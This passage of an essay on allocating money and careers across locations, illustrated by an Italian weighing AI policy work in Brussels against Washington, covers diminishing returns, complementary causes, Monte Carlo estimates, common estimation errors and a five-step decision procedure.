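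Diminishing returns are the main reason to spread money anyway, and how strong a reason depends on how much the funder has. Suppose that other donors already spend £50 million a year in Washington and £5 million in Brussels, and that results grow with the logarithm of spending, with a multiplier of 100 for Washington and 15 for Brussels. An extra £1 million then adds:

- **In Washington:** 100 × ln(51/50) = 1.98 units
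- **In Brussels:** 15 × ln(6/5) = 2.73 units

A donor with £1 million should give it all to Brussels. But once Brussels has £7.5 million in total, the next pound does as much good in either city. A foundation with £20 million does the most good by giving about £4.8 million to Brussels and £15.2 million to Washington. So two funders with the same beliefs can be right to give quite differently, and a small donor who copies a large foundation's portfolio is probably making a mistake.

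Spreading also makes sense when work in one place makes work in another more valuable. *When causes multiply*, an EA Forum post, shows that if the results of two causes multiply, a funder should divide money in proportion to their output elasticities. An output elasticity is the percentage by which the overall result improves when spending on one cause rises by 1 per cent. For example, testing methods developed in London and enforcement powers in Brussels are each of little use without the other. If 1 per cent more spending on enforcement improved the result by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more on testing improved it by 0.3 per cent, the ideal split would be two to one in favour of enforcement.

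That split applies to everyone's combined spending. *When causes multiply* points out that a group with little influence on the total should often support whichever cause is further below its ideal share, which again means concentrating on one cause.

Spreading grants across places also helps a funder learn. After making one small grant in Seoul, a funder knows far more when considering another there. This justifies a few experimental grants, as long as somebody checks what they achieved.

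Each person can work in only one city, but together their choices form a portfolio, even if nobody plans it. If enough people followed the Italian to double the number working in Brussels, diminishing returns would halve what the next person adds there. The ratio between Brussels and Washington would fall from 10 to 5, below the threshold of 6.7, so the next Italian should go to Washington.

### How the estimates go wrong

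Estimates of a project's value can be uncertain by orders of magnitude even after it is finished. In 2016, the Effective Altruism Foundation launched a ballot initiative in Zürich to increase the city's development aid and direct it to cost-effective programmes. Voters passed a modified version in 2019, which roughly doubled the aid budget to about $8 million a year. The Effective Institutions Project later estimated the value of launching the campaign, using the 9 per cent chance of success that the campaigners had given it at the time. The estimate ranged from 40 to 20,000 wellbeing-adjusted life years, a 500-fold range, and the value of a job in AI policy is even harder to estimate.

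The project recommends Monte Carlo simulation for such estimates. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain number from its plausible range, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the Italian thinks the ratio of the two chances is most likely around 10, but could easily be anywhere from 1 to 100. If this is a 90 per cent range, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, Brussels comes out ahead in only about 61 per cent of the draws, which is much less decisive than the comparison of 0.0015 with 0.0010 made it look.

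Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. The average ratio in that simulation is about 27 because a few enormous values pull it up, and this makes Brussels look four times as good as Washington. Someone who relies on the average is counting on unlikely cases in which they become extraordinarily influential, so they should first be able to describe how that might happen.

Double counting is easier to fix. Suppose the Italian hears that officials in Brussels welcome advice on AI safety, and doubles both the EU's relevance and their own chance of making a difference. The estimated value of working in Brussels then quadruples because of one fact. The officials' openness to advice doesn't change how much is at stake in the EU's decisions, so it should count only toward Δ.

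A similar problem arises when one institution is part of another. The landscape analysis handled this by crediting the parent body only for its direct influence on the smaller one, such as choosing its leader. Someone comparing the European Commission with its AI Office could do the same.

A less obvious mistake is to multiply averages when relevance and tractability move in opposite directions. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, the EU's relevance is 20, but companies lobby so hard that the Italian has no effect. In the other, its relevance is 10 and the Italian adds 2 in 10,000. The averages are 15 and 1 in 10,000, as in the original example, and their product is 0.0015. Multiplying within each future and then averaging gives half of 20 × 0 plus half of 10 × 0.0002, which is 0.0010 and eliminates Brussels's lead over Washington.

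Someone who already prefers Brussels can also raise the EU's relevance from 9 to 15 to justify the choice. Charity Entrepreneurship guards against this by fixing its questions, criteria and weights before anyone looks at the options. A person choosing a city can write down estimates before reading the job advertisements, and ask a friend who doesn't know their preference to fill in the same table. It also helps to imagine that the offer had come from the other city. If the Italian would then have called the Brussels Effect unproven, it is probably not the real reason for going to Brussels.

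### A procedure for deciding

The following steps need a few weeks of part-time work, apart from any fellowship or trial project.

1. **Eliminate.** Cross out every place where the law, a visa or a family obligation makes the work impossible, so that no high score elsewhere can bring it back. Write down what the work is meant to achieve, because this determines which gains count towards relevance.

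2. **Estimate.** For each remaining option, name one decision that the work could affect and give a low, a middle and a high figure for R, Δ and C. Ratios between places are enough. If one option wins even with its own low figures and its rivals' high ones, the choice is made, as it probably is for the American above.

3. **Find the deciding assumption.** Change one figure at a time within its range and see which change reverses the answer. For the Italian, there are three candidates: whether the ratio of the two chances is above 6.7, whether the fast scenario is less than 42 per cent likely, and whether the EU's relevance is above 10. More research on anything else won't affect the decision.

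4. **Test that assumption cheaply.** Interviews cost almost nothing, and 80,000 Hours recommends talking to people who have worked in or near the places in question. The Italian could ask former AI Office staff to name something that happened differently because they were there, and ask Europeans at Washington think tanks the same. People who left disappointed are worth finding, because they are harder to meet than those who stayed. A fellowship or a short project gives better evidence about fit. Horizon and TechCongress, for example, run fellowships that can get people into American policy work quickly. A funder can make one small grant, and an advocacy group can send someone for a month. Mercy For Animals carried out detailed studies of the six highest-ranked countries in East and Southeast Asia before deciding whether to expand there.

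5. **Choose, and set a date to review the choice.** The date should come before the next costly commitment, such as a permanent contract or a second degree. Next to it, write what result would count as a reason to leave, for instance that after a year no official has used anything the person wrote.

Whether a longer test is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to change the decision. A three-month trial project takes up 5 per cent of the Italian's five years, so if it does no good in itself, it loses about 0.05 × 0.0015 = 0.000075. Suppose the project has a 30 per cent chance of showing that Washington is better by 0.0005. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.00015, twice the loss. If the Italian would go to Brussels whatever the project showed, the gain is zero, and it would be better to start the job three months earlier.
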